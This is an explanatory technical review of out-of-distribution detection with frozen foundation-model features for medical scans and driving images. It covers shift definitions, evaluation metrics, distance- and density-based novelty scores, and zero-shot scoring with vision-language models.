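# Foundation-model features for out-of-distribution detection in medical and driving images

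## What does it mean for a scan or a road image to be out of distribution?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising that an input differs in kind from the data behind a machine-learning system. Images of the same kind as this reference set are in-distribution (ID), and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the name to 2017, although statisticians had already studied outliers for decades. A hospital could use a detector to hold back scans that its diagnostic software is not fit to assess, and a self-driving car could use one to hand control to a person. Many recent detectors use foundation models, which are large models that their developers pretrain on broad data and other people reuse for many tasks. For images, detectors use the model's encoder, which turns an image into a vector of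 numbers called its features. The features are frozen when nobody retrains the encoder's weights for the new task.

### Confidence on unfamiliar images

A standard image classifier computes one raw score for each class it knows and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The probabilities always add up to one, so a classifier for cats and dogs cannot answer "neither" and has to divide the probability for an airplane between cat and dog. The split may be uneven, in which case the output may not look like doubt. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the classifier learns only the features that tell cats from dogs, and an airplane may happen to have some of them. In a small experiment, they trained a network on airplanes, cats and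 trucks, then measured how far images of dogs lay from the training images in the network's own features. That distance separated dogs from familiar images barely better than chance.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that as an input moves away from the origin in almost any direction, a ReLU network's softmax probability for one class approaches 100%. ReLU networks are a common type whose units pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input. An input moving outward eventually enters a region that extends forever, where one class's score outgrows the rest. Pixels have a minimum and a maximum value, so no photograph lies infinitely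 far out, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not carry over directly to images.

Classifiers can also be overconfident on real images. For *OpenMIBOOD*, a set of medical benchmarks, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to name the instruments in videos of human gallbladder surgery. Its "Grasper" predictions had an average probability of 79% on familiar footage and 94% on footage of robotic instruments operating on pig kidneys. A rule that accepts high-confidence predictions would therefore have accepted the pig footage.

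Medical classifiers can also miss out-of-distribution images because their training data is narrow, according to *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025). If every training image is an X-ray, recognizing an X-ray doesn't help tell one disease from another, so a network that keeps only what helps predict the labels will discard that information. The paper proves that none of it survives under ideal compression when domain features are independent of class features. Real networks compress less completely, but classifiers trained on medical images still had an error rate of 53% (on the FPR95 measure explained below) when the unfamiliar images were handwritten digits. Frozen features from a broadly pretrained model cut the error to 0.9% on images from outside the domain, but the error was 79.7% on unseen classes from inside it. It remains unclear whether pretraining helps with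 those unseen classes.

A novelty detector computes a number for each image and flags the image if the number exceeds a threshold. The number measures how novel the image is, which is different from how uncertain a classifier is about it. Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024) point out in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* that a classifier can be uncertain about an ordinary image because two classes overlap, as with a lesion on the border between benign and malignant. An image can also be novel without causing any uncertainty, as happened with the pig-kidney footage.

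### New content and new appearance

The usual definitions start from the joint distribution of images and labels. In a semantic shift, the image shows something outside the known classes, so both the labels and the distribution of images change. In a covariate shift, only the distribution of images changes, and the old labels remain valid. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes and gives a driving example of each. A bicycle is a semantic shift for a system that has no bicycle category. Driving at night is a covariate shift, since the categories are familiar but performance is likely to drop.

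For chest X-rays, *CLASP* (Islam, Panambur and colleagues, 2026) uses normal and pneumonia images as the reference set. It treats X-rays with other findings as semantic shift and X-rays of children as covariate shift. For driving, *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) uses Cityscapes, a collection of urban street scenes, as the reference set. Its examples of semantic shift include Lost and Found, a dataset of real hazards lying on the road in otherwise matching conditions, and its examples of covariate shift include Cityscapes scenes with artificial fog.

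A shift can also be near or far, depending on how closely its images resemble the ID images. In the tissue-slide part of OpenMIBOOD, cells of a different tumour type, imaged on the same scanner at the same institution, are a near-shift. Cervical cells from an unrelated test, prepared with another stain, are a far-shift, and a holiday photograph would be further still. In driving images, the thinnest artificial fog is a near-shift from Cityscapes. An Indian city street is a much larger shift because the objects, surroundings and weather all differ.

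A near-shift can be of either kind. Light fog changes almost every pixel slightly, while a small box on the asphalt changes a few pixels completely. A detector may well be good at detecting one and very poor at detecting the other, and an average over "near-shift" images would hide this difference.

### The dispute over the labels

These definitions come from work on everyday photographs, where a shift that preserves the label is usually mild. In medicine it can be drastic. Hong and colleagues imagine a classifier that distinguishes two lung findings, opacity and pleural effusion, on chest X-rays. If a patient has lung opacity, the correct label for both a poor-contrast X-ray and a CT slice is "lung opacity", so both images are covariate shifts under these definitions. The classifier may still label the X-ray correctly because the image keeps much of what the classifier relies on. But the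 CT slice has such different geometry and appearance that any answer is meaningless.

To fix this, they add a separate category, contextual shift, for a change in the type of scan or the part of the body. They keep semantic shift for a new class of target, such as an unlisted disease. Covariate shift covers changes in imaging view, image quality, acquisition and processing, and patient group. A contextual shift probably means that someone has given the system the wrong file, so the system should reject it. Semantic and covariate cases are worth keeping, because developers can use them to extend the model later.

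Gutbrod and colleagues decide against this scheme because it does not account for some semantic shifts, such as those between species. They use the categories covariate-shifted ID, near-OOD and far-OOD, which come from benchmarks of natural images. They add the rule that a change of context counts as near-OOD if it is large enough that one would expect unreliable classification. For example, their brain classifier is used to identify Alzheimer's disease on MRI scans. CT scans of the same people count as near-OOD because brain shrinkage is harder to see on CT. MRI scans made with a different contrast setting count as covariate-shifted ID, although this is also a change of modality in the benchmark's terms.

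Ju, Zhou and colleagues (2025) apply the original definition literally in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models*. They class a CT scan given to an X-ray model as a covariate shift. They class colon tissue given to a lung-tissue model the same way, because "benign" and "adenocarcinoma" are valid labels for both organs.

| Test image | Gutbrod and colleagues | Hong and colleagues | Ju and colleagues |
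|---|---|---|---|
| Same type of scan, new scanner | Covariate-shifted ID | Covariate | Covariate |
| Disease missing from the reference set | Near-OOD | Semantic | Semantic |
| CT scan, model built for another type of scan | Near-OOD | Contextual | Covariate |
| Different organ | Far-OOD (heart scan, brain model) | Contextual | Covariate (colon tissue, lung model) |

Hong's scheme is easier to apply because the type of scan and the body part are matters of fact, whereas the OpenMIBOOD rule requires predicting how a classifier will behave. But the OpenMIBOOD rule addresses what people care about, which is whether the classifier will fail. With these different definitions, "covariate shift" may mean a new scanner in one paper and include a change of organ that any pathologist would spot in another.

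Researchers also disagree about whether a detector should flag covariate shift, such as a change of scanner. Yang and colleagues note in their 2021 survey that researchers mostly use covariate-shifted images to test generalisation, because the labels are still valid and a good classifier should get them right. The OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark for natural images follows that logic in its "full-spectrum" test, which treats covariate-shifted images as ID and counts flagging them as a mistake. Ju and colleagues also call their test full-spectrum, but they expect the detector to flag both kinds of shift.

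Gutbrod and colleagues favor flagging, at least in medicine, where training data are often too scarce or too private to make a classifier robust. That seems right for a hospital that has not yet checked its software on the new machine. Once the hospital has confirmed that the software works on that machine, flagging its scans only produces unnecessary alarms.

### The encoders

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP at OpenAI on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. CLIP is a vision-language model (VLM) with one encoder for images and one for text, and both output vectors in the same space. A training batch of N images and their N texts allows N² pairings. Training raises the cosine similarity (the closeness in direction) of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N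 false ones. Their batch size of 32,768 gives more than a billion comparisons per step. To classify an image with CLIP, one writes a sentence for each class, such as "a chest X-ray showing pneumonia", encodes the sentences, and picks the one closest to the image. This procedure is called zero-shot because it needs no training on the task's own images.

DINOv2 learns by self-supervision, taking its training signal from images alone, without text. A student network learns to reproduce a teacher network's output for a different view of the same picture, and to predict the features of patches hidden from it. The largest version has 1.1 billion parameters. According to *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), DINOv2 was the first self-supervised model to match or beat open-source versions of CLIP on a range of tasks. It has no text encoder, so a detector that uses DINOv2 alone has to compare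 an image with other images rather than with class names.

DINOv3 is Meta's successor to DINOv2. *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025) gives its size as 6.7 billion parameters, and *UltraBench 2* (2026) gives its training set as 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts. Encoders of this type produce a feature vector for each small patch of the image as well as one for the whole, and in long training runs of large models the patch features deteriorated. Siméoni and colleagues countered this with Gram anchoring, which takes the table of similarities between all pairs of patches and pushes it, late in training, towards the corresponding table from an earlier and cleaner stage of the teacher. This preserves the relations between patches while leaving the features themselves free to change. Good patch features matter for finding a single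 strange object in a street, because a summary of the whole image may miss it. Most users will use one of the smaller models that Meta distilled from the large one.

Medical VLMs are trained like CLIP, but on clinical images and their descriptions. Ju and colleagues divide them into general models, which cover many types of medical image, and specialist models. BiomedCLIP and UniMedCLIP are general, while FLAIR specialises in the eye, QuiltNet in pathology slides and MedCLIP in radiology. The vocabulary of all these models is much closer to a clinician's than CLIP's is, but they were trained on far less data. BiomedCLIP, one of the two encoders that Islam and colleagues use, was trained on fifteen million image-text pairs, less than 4% as many as CLIP.

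### Reading the scores

Suppose a detector scores 20 ID images and 20 OOD images, and we rank all 40 from most familiar to most novel. The order is 10 ID, 2 OOD, 9 ID, 18 OOD, and 1 ID, so the image with the most novel score is ID.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD image gets a higher novelty score than a random ID image. The 20 OOD and 20 ID images here form 400 pairs. Eighteen of the OOD images score higher than 19 ID images each, and the other two score higher than 10 each, so 362 pairs are ranked correctly and the AUROC is 90.5%. Chance is 50%, and a lower value means that OOD images tend to get lower novelty scores than ID images. On the pig-kidney footage, the detectors that relied on the classifier's own confidence averaged about 34%.

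FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that gives a 95% true positive rate, so its meaning depends on which class counts as positive. Keser and colleagues treat ID as positive. They set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ID images, and report the share of OOD images it also accepts. In the example, accepting 19 of the 20 ID images lets in 2 of the 20 OOD images, so FPR95 is 10%. Islam and colleagues treat OOD as positive, so they report the share of ID images that the detector flags when it catches 95% of OOD images. With the same detector and scores, catching 19 of the 20 OOD images means flagging 10 of the 20 ID images, so FPR95 is 50%.

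Both readings are useful, but their numbers should not be compared directly. The version in Keser and colleagues measures how many strange scenes a car maker's detector would miss if it raised false alarms on one ordinary scene in twenty. The CLASP version measures how many ordinary scans hospital staff would have to recheck to catch nearly every strange one. *ALOOD* (2026), which looks for unknown objects in a car's laser scans, follows the ID-based reading. OpenMIBOOD appears to do the same. It names OOD as the positive class but sets its threshold where 95% of the ID data are classified correctly. The share of ID images flagged at that threshold is always 5%, so the errors it counts must be accepted OOD images.

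Average precision (AP), the area under the precision-recall curve, suits cases where OOD items are rare, such as the few pixels that an unknown object fills in a road image. To calculate it, we go down the line from the most novel end, record the share of items so far that are OOD each time we reach an OOD item, and average those shares. In the example, AP is 84%. If the ID group were a hundred times larger and the pattern of the line stayed the same, AUROC would remain at 90.5% and both versions of FPR95 would not change, but AP would fall to about 8% because a hundred ID items would come before the first OOD one. AP also depends on which group counts as positive, so *ALOOD* reports it both ways.

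## How does a frozen image encoder become a novelty detector?

Turning a frozen encoder into a novelty detector requires a set of familiar images and a rule for comparing a new image's vector with theirs.

### From reference images to an alarm

The procedure starts by running every reference image through the encoder once and storing the vectors. Keser and colleagues chose Cityscapes as the reference set because the driving system they want to protect was trained on the same images. The next step is to fit a model of how these vectors are distributed, which can be as simple as their average. Each new image then goes through the same encoder, and the fitted model turns its vector into a novelty score to compare with the threshold. Because the encoder stays frozen, it can serve many detectors, each with its own reference set.

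Most current encoders are vision transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into patches and process them together with one extra slot, the class token. Detectors usually use the token's final vector, which summarises the image. It has 384 numbers in a small ViT and 768 in a base-size one. Some self-supervised models have a small extra network on top during pretraining. Cappio Borlino, Lu and Tommasi (2024), in *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, got better detection when they removed this network and used the features beneath it.

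The threshold can be set from ID data alone. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), the user picks α, the share of familiar images that may trigger a false alarm, sorts the novelty scores of the n reference images in ascending order, and takes the score at position n(1 − α). With 1,000 images and α = 0.05, that is the 950th score. *MaRS* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2026) uses the 95th percentile of scores on separate ID validation images. This is safer because a fitted model matches the images it was fitted to more closely than new images of the same kind. Keser and colleagues instead choose the threshold using a few ID and a few OOD samples, which works well only if later OOD images resemble those samples.

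### Closeness to familiar images

The cheapest score is the cosine similarity between the new image's vector f and the mean f̄ of the reference vectors:

cos(f, f̄) = f · f̄ / (‖f‖ ‖f̄‖)

Here ‖f‖ is the length of f, and a low similarity means a novel image. Keser and colleagues also test the average of the cosine similarities to all n reference images, which takes n comparisons instead of one. If every reference vector is scaled to length one before averaging, the two versions differ only by a constant factor, so they rank all images identically.

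A single mean describes only one cluster well. If a hospital has two scanners whose images form two clusters, the mean lies in the empty space between them, and an image unlike either scanner's output could be scored as the most familiar.

The k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) score avoids this problem because it makes no assumption about the shape of the data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) scale all vectors to length one and use the Euclidean distance from the new vector to its k-th nearest reference vector as the novelty score. For vectors of length one, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so the nearest neighbours are those with the most similar direction. With a larger k, a single stray image in the reference set can no longer give a strange image a low novelty score. Cappio Borlino and colleagues nevertheless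 got their best results with k = 1.

A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around the reference images. It maps each vector f to φ(f) in a space with more dimensions and looks for the plane that separates the mapped points from the origin by the widest margin. Formally, it chooses w, ρ and the slacks ξᵢ to minimise

½‖w‖² + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ − ρ, subject to w · φ(fᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

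The slack ξᵢ measures how far reference image i falls on the wrong side of the plane, and ν, between 0 and 1, limits the share of reference images that may fall there. A new image's familiarity is w · φ(f) − ρ. The plane in the larger space corresponds to a curved boundary in the original feature space, so the SVM can fit shapes that a single mean cannot.

### Directions that rarely vary

All of these scores can miss a small but very unusual change. Suppose an encoder outputs two features, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.1 across the familiar images, which are centred on (0, 0). One new image lands at (2, 0) and another at (0, 0.5). The image at (2, 0) is four times as far from the centre, but it is only one standard deviation away, where familiar images are common. The image at (0, 0.5) is five standard deviations away, where there are almost none.

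The Mahalanobis distance accounts for this. With μ as the mean of the reference vectors and Σ as their covariance matrix, its square is

D²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) = Σᵢ yᵢ² / λᵢ

On the right, yᵢ is the deviation along the i-th principal direction of the data, λᵢ is the variance along that direction, and the sum runs over all directions. The image at (2, 0) scores 4/4 = 1, and the one at (0, 0.5) scores 0.25/0.01 = 25.

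The Mahalanobis distance can be computed with or without class labels. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compute a mean for each class and one shared covariance matrix, then take the distance to the nearest class mean. A "relative" version subtracts the distance under a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, use only the single Gaussian, which performed about as well as the class-based distance in most of their tests.

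They also tested which feature directions help with classification and which help with detection. Their network classified CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, and the OOD images were house numbers. The network's final layer had 512 features. A simple classifier using only the nine principal directions with the most variance was 94.1% accurate, as good as one using all 512, while one using the other 503 was only 20.5% accurate. Those 503 directions were better for detection, where the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 94.05% on them, compared with 88.1% on the top nine and 93.9% on all 512. House numbers differ greatly from animals and vehicles, so the experiment does not show that subtler changes appear in the same directions.

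Many plausibly would, because features barely vary along a direction that encodes something all the reference images share. For X-rays from one machine, that could be the machine's characteristic contrast, and a new scanner would then stand out just as (0, 0.5) does. An unseen disease could instead move the features along directions in which ordinary patients already differ. That would resemble the shift to (2, 0), and even a perfectly estimated Mahalanobis distance would be small.

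Small variances are hard to estimate. A covariance matrix for 768 features has 295,296 separate entries, and with too few images some estimated variances are zero, so the matrix has no inverse. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) uses a simple form of covariance shrinkage, adding a constant λ to the variance in every direction so that none is below λ. But directions with little variation then count for less, as the two-feature example shows.

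| Novelty score | Image at (2, 0) | Image at (0, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the mean | 2 | 0.5 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 1 | 25 |
| The same with λ = 0.01 | 1.0 | 12.5 |
| The same with λ = 1 | 0.8 | 0.25 |

Above a λ of about 0.26, the wrong image again looks more novel. Too little shrinkage is also a problem. Without shrinkage, the squared distances of the reference images always average exactly d, the number of features. With 768 Gaussian features and 1,535 reference images, the size of a skin-lesion set in *MaRS*, new images of the same kind average about twice that value. A threshold set on the reference images' own scores would then flag nearly every ordinary patient, which is a strong reason to set it on images not used in the fit.

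### Densities and residuals

A Gaussian mixture model replaces the single Gaussian with K of them:

p(f) = Σₖ πₖ N(f | μₖ, Σₖ)

Each component has its own mean, covariance matrix and weight πₖ, and the weights add up to one. The novelty score is −log p(f). A mixture suits the hospital with two scanners because each scanner can have its own component. But it needs K covariance matrices, each estimated from only part of the data. Keser and colleagues choose K with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters.

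A normalizing flow is a neural network g that turns the complicated distribution of features into a standard Gaussian, through steps that one can reverse exactly. The density of a feature vector then follows from

log p(f) = log N(g(f) | 0, I) + log |det J(f)|

where the last term, built from the matrix J of g's derivatives, corrects for how much g stretches or squeezes space near f. In RealNVP, the flow that Keser and colleagues use, each layer splits the features into two groups x₁ and x₂. It leaves x₁ alone and replaces x₂ with x₂ · exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁), where s and t are small networks. The layer is easy to reverse because x₁ is still there to recompute s and t, and its correction term is just the sum of the outputs of s. A flow can fit almost any shape, but somebody has to train it.

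An unusual image can still have features in a region of high density. Samples from a standard Gaussian with 768 dimensions almost all lie about 28 units from the centre, although the density is highest at the centre. An image whose features fell at the centre would therefore score as extremely familiar under a density score or a Mahalanobis distance, despite being unlike every reference image. Barkley and colleagues introduce ReSCOPED, a detector that addresses this with a small diffusion model trained on the frozen features. It computes the squared slope of the log-density at the new image's features, divides it by a measure of the curvature there, and checks whether the ratio is typical of familiar images.

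Residual methods ask how badly a model of familiar images reconstructs a new one. In the linear version, principal component analysis (PCA) finds the q directions with the most variance. With these directions as the columns of a matrix U, the residual and the score are

r = (I − UUᵀ)(z − μ), score = ‖r‖²

If we keep only the first direction in the two-feature example, the squared residual is 0 for the image at (2, 0) and 0.25 for the one at (0, 0.5), so the method ranks the two correctly. But it treats all the discarded directions alike, so with hundreds of features, a few noisy directions can outweigh a stable one.

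MaRS, short for Mahalanobis Residual Scoring, combines a residual with a Mahalanobis distance. Di Salvo and colleagues train an autoencoder, a network that squeezes each feature vector through a narrow middle layer of 128 numbers and then tries to restore it, on the ID features alone. For a new vector z with reconstruction ẑ, the residual is r = z − ẑ, and the score is

S(z) = rᵀ Σᵣ⁻¹ r

with Σᵣ as the covariance matrix of the residuals on familiar images. The plain squared length of r would count an error of a given size equally in every direction. MaRS counts it heavily where the autoencoder is normally accurate. The two-feature arithmetic applies again, with reconstruction errors in place of the features themselves.

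For features of tissue-slide cells, over 90% of the residual variance lay in fewer than a third of the directions. Di Salvo and colleagues then compared these residuals with those of breast cells from an unrelated test. The squared size of the breast-cell residuals, relative to that of the ID residuals, was on average 1.64 times as large in the low-variance directions as in the high-variance ones. This supports the mechanism, though the test was again a far shift. Across their medical tests, MaRS's average AUROC was less than one percentage point higher than the best rival's.

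The methods also differ in what they store and compute, with n reference images and d features:

| Method | What it stores | Work per new image, after encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the mean | One vector | About d multiplications |
| kNN | All n vectors | About n × d |
| One-class SVM | At least a share ν of the n vectors | About d for each stored vector |
| Mahalanobis distance | A mean and a d × d matrix | About d² |
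| Gaussian mixture | K means and K matrices | About K × d² |
| Normalizing flow | A trained network | One pass through the network |
| PCA residual | A mean and q directions | About q × d |
| MaRS | An autoencoder and a d × d matrix | One pass, plus about d² |

With 768 features, computing a Mahalanobis distance takes about 590,000 multiplications, far fewer than the encoder itself needs. A full kNN search over a million reference images takes about 768 million and requires keeping all the vectors in memory. That is acceptable for a hospital archive but awkward in a car, unless the reference set is condensed first.

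### What normalization removes

L2 normalization divides every feature vector by its length, so only its direction remains. In the two-feature example, the effect depends on where the centre lies. If the centre moves to (10, 0), the first feature is roughly the length of the vector. The first image moves to (12, 0), and normalization maps it to the same point as the centre, removing variation that did not matter. The second image, at (10, 0.5), still points more than four standard deviations away from the usual direction, so the signal is kept.

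If the centre is at (0, 10) instead, the second image, at (0, 10.5), differs from it only in length, so normalization removes the signal completely.

With ordinary image classifiers, the first case appears to be more common. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) studied 44 models that classify ImageNet-1k, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. One of their test sets was NINCO, which Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) introduced in *In or Out?* because other OOD test sets for ImageNet contained ID images, so detectors were penalized for correct answers. With the SwinV2-B classifier, the Mahalanobis distance accepted 58.2% of the NINCO images at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, and 31.3% after normalization. Averaged over all 44 models and five test sets, normalization reduced this version of FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%.

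If a class's feature vectors followed a Gaussian in so many dimensions, their lengths would be nearly equal. Müller and Hein found that the lengths of SwinV2-B's vectors varied far more. Longer vectors got higher novelty scores, whether or not the image was familiar. Plain black images tend to give short vectors, so a detector can accept them as familiar. Without length normalization, SwinV2-B's detector failed on 10 of 17 kinds of synthetic noise image; with it, the detector failed on none. A few models gained nothing from normalization, mainly ViTs from one training recipe whose vector lengths were already fairly uniform.

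Cappio Borlino and colleagues trace the problem with feature-vector length to the usual training loss for classifiers. Once an image is classified correctly, the network can reduce the loss further by lengthening the vector, so the length is only weakly related to the image's content. In their tests, normalizing the vectors to the same length raised the AUROC of a ViT classifier's kNN detector from 63.2% to 70.5% but did not bring the same benefit to contrastive self-supervised encoders.

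Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, vary the degree of normalization by dividing each feature vector z by ‖z‖^β, where β = 0 leaves it unchanged and β = 1 normalizes it fully. They choose β from the geometry of the ID features alone, which typically works better than a fixed β. They also found that the success of Mahalanobis detectors depends heavily on the encoder and how it was trained.

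Di Salvo and colleagues compared features from before and after the encoder's final LayerNorm, which centres and rescales each vector's entries. This step improved the rival methods but harmed MaRS. They attribute the harm to LayerNorm flattening the differences in variance that MaRS relies on. That explanation is incomplete, because a Mahalanobis distance is unaffected by any fixed stretching of the feature space. The harm must come from rescaling each image's features by a different amount, or from the new scale's effect on the autoencoder's training. Anyone building a detector should therefore test normalization separately for each combination of encoder and score.

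### Why near-shift looked solvable

An encoder pretrained on a broad collection of images has to represent much more than a narrowly trained classifier does, so researchers had reason to hope it would separate even classes that a small network confuses.

A result from Fort and colleagues made this hope popular. Their reference set was CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, and their OOD images came from CIFAR-10. This is a near-shift in content, since both sets show animals and vehicles in the same format. Using a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet, they raised the best AUROC from about 85% to about 96%. They also tried the task themselves and estimated human performance at 96%.

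However, Fort and colleagues fine-tuned the whole ViT on CIFAR-100 before measuring Mahalanobis distances, so those features were not frozen. In their illustration of the feature space, the untuned ViT separated the familiar classes from each other but did not give the outliers clearly higher scores. Pretraining with labels also mattered. A self-supervised ViT reached an AUROC of 88.8% after fine-tuning, compared with 93.1% for a label-pretrained ViT that they stopped early to match the self-supervised model's classification accuracy.

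Better encoders have since closed most of that gap. In 2026, Barkley and colleagues reached 94.3% on the same pair of datasets, using ReSCOPED on a frozen DINOv3 encoder without labels. They tested 59 combinations of encoder and task, in images and in text. As the encoders grew, it mattered less whether they used ReSCOPED, which trains a diffusion model, or a plain Mahalanobis distance, which fits a covariance matrix.

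CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, and results on larger images are weaker. Cappio Borlino and colleagues built a benchmark from five collections of larger images, covering textures, aerial views, scenes, car models and everyday objects. They split each collection's classes into a familiar and an unfamiliar half, so the two halves differ in content but share a source. Frozen DINOv2 features with kNN had the best average AUROC among the untuned methods, 79.8%, but accepted 66.7% of the unfamiliar images at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones. With ImageNet as the reference set and OOD images from quite different collections, frozen DINOv2 reached an AUROC of 92.5% and accepted 31.6% of the OOD images.

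The kNN search was unnecessary in this benchmark. Comparing each image with one average vector per class gave an AUROC of 79.0%, and using ten cluster centres per class gave 81.5%, slightly better than keeping every reference image. Retraining DINOv2 on the familiar classes raised the AUROC to 88.6% in the five-collection test but worsened detection when ImageNet was the reference.

In a harder part of the same benchmark, the test images also differ in style from the reference images, for example clip art instead of photographs. The detector should still accept a familiar object in an unfamiliar style. DINOv2's AUROC fell to 72.2% at best, while CLIP, using only the names of the familiar classes, reached 81.7%. A comparison with reference images responds to changes in both style and content, and the user cannot tell from the score which of the two caused an alarm.

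*Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for untuned features. The study tested base-size versions of six encoders, with ImageNet-1k as the reference set, on four standard OOD sets covering plants and animals, scenes, places and textures. DINOv2 with kNN accepted 29.27% of the OOD images on average, at the same threshold. SigLIP, a later model of the CLIP type, accepted 54.23%, even though the CLIP-type models used the best of four scoring rules.

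The gap was much wider on NINCO and ImageNet-O, two sets meant to be harder, where DINOv2 accepted 8.9% and SigLIP 77.17%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that CLIP-type training does little to make an encoder keep fine detail, because a caption describes an image only as a whole. DINOv2's training includes predicting hidden patches, which encourages it to keep that detail.

The ranking is believable, but the 8.9% is less certain. The paper's tables confirm the 29.27% but omit the results for the harder sets, which are reported only in the text and a chart. It is also odd for a detector to do three times better on the hard sets than on the easy ones. If 8.9% is the plain average for the two harder sets, NINCO and ImageNet-O, the rate on NINCO can be at most 17.8%, and that would require a perfect score on ImageNet-O. Müller and Hein's best NINCO result, across 44 models that had all learned ImageNet's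 own classes, was 18.4%, and kNN on that same model gave 38.7%. DINOv2 may be that much better, but the figure is too uncertain to plan around until a table confirms it.

Part of the answer may be how these test sets were made. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reports that ImageNet-O's images were chosen because an older network, ResNet-50, confidently assigned them to an ImageNet class. Images chosen this way are not necessarily hard for DINOv2. NINCO's images come from outside ImageNet's collection process, so they may also look slightly different, and a detector could use that difference without recognising the new content.

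Rozumnyi and colleagues removed this shortcut by looking for OOD images inside ImageNet itself. Another team had relabelled the validation set and left 2,597 images without a valid class. The annotators for *Fi-ImageNet-1k* examined each one and kept the 655 that clearly showed something outside the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, which ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray. These images went through the same collection and checking as the familiar ones, so they differ almost entirely in content.

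Every combination of model and detector accepted at least 51% of the unfamiliar images at the usual threshold. Among the ImageNet classifiers, each tested with 21 detectors, the lowest rate was 64.4%, from a linear classifier on frozen features of the 7-billion-parameter DINOv3, with a normalized relative Mahalanobis distance as the detector. These images are an extreme case, because the people who first labelled ImageNet had mislabelled every one. But the 64.4% is close to the 66.7% that Cappio Borlino and colleagues measured on ordinary classes, and in both tests the unfamiliar images came from the same source as the familiar ones.

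## Can an image-text model flag unfamiliar medical images from class names alone?

A hospital without reference images can still list the conditions its software recognises. Because a vision-language model places text and images in the same space, the names of those conditions can replace reference images. A detector that uses names this way is called a zero-shot scorer.

### From class names to a score

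Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, introduced the standard zero-shot scorer, Maximum Concept Matching (MCM). MCM begins like zero-shot classification with CLIP, by computing the cosine similarity sᵢ between the new image and a prompt for each of the K ID classes, such as "this is a photo of a dog". A softmax converts the similarities into probabilities, and the score is the largest of them:

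MCM(x) = maxᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

A high value means a familiar image. The temperature τ controls how much the softmax amplifies small differences between similarities. Ming and colleagues use τ = 1. CLIP normally uses 0.01, and at that setting MCM is the ordinary maximum softmax probability, according to *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?* (2023).

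Suppose a detector for chest X-rays has two prompts, one for pneumonia and one for a normal chest.

| Image | Similarity to "pneumonia" | Similarity to "normal" | MCM at τ = 1 | MCM at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray with clear pneumonia | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| Image that fits neither prompt well | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| Borderline X-ray | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The second image fits both prompts worse than the first by 0.10. That is a large drop, since CLIP's typical similarities are about 0.3 for matching pairs and 0.1 for other pairs, according to *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The two images still get identical scores because a softmax depends only on the differences between similarities, so the detector misses a drop that is the same for every prompt. The borderline X-ray fits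 both prompts well but gets the lowest possible score, so the detector would flag it first.

With two classes, the score depends only on the gap g between the two similarities:

MCM = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/τ))

This rises with g at every temperature, so changing the temperature changes the scores but not the order of the images, and the AUROC stays the same. A two-class medical test of MCM therefore measures only whether the model favours one diagnosis over the other more strongly on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones.

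The MCM score is more informative when there are many classes. At τ = 1, the similarities are close enough that MCM is roughly (1 + s_max − s̄)/K, where s̄ is the average similarity over all prompts. With 1,000 classes, s̄ measures how well the image fits text in general, and the best match for a familiar object stands out above that baseline. With two classes, s̄ is a poor baseline because the best match makes up half of the average.

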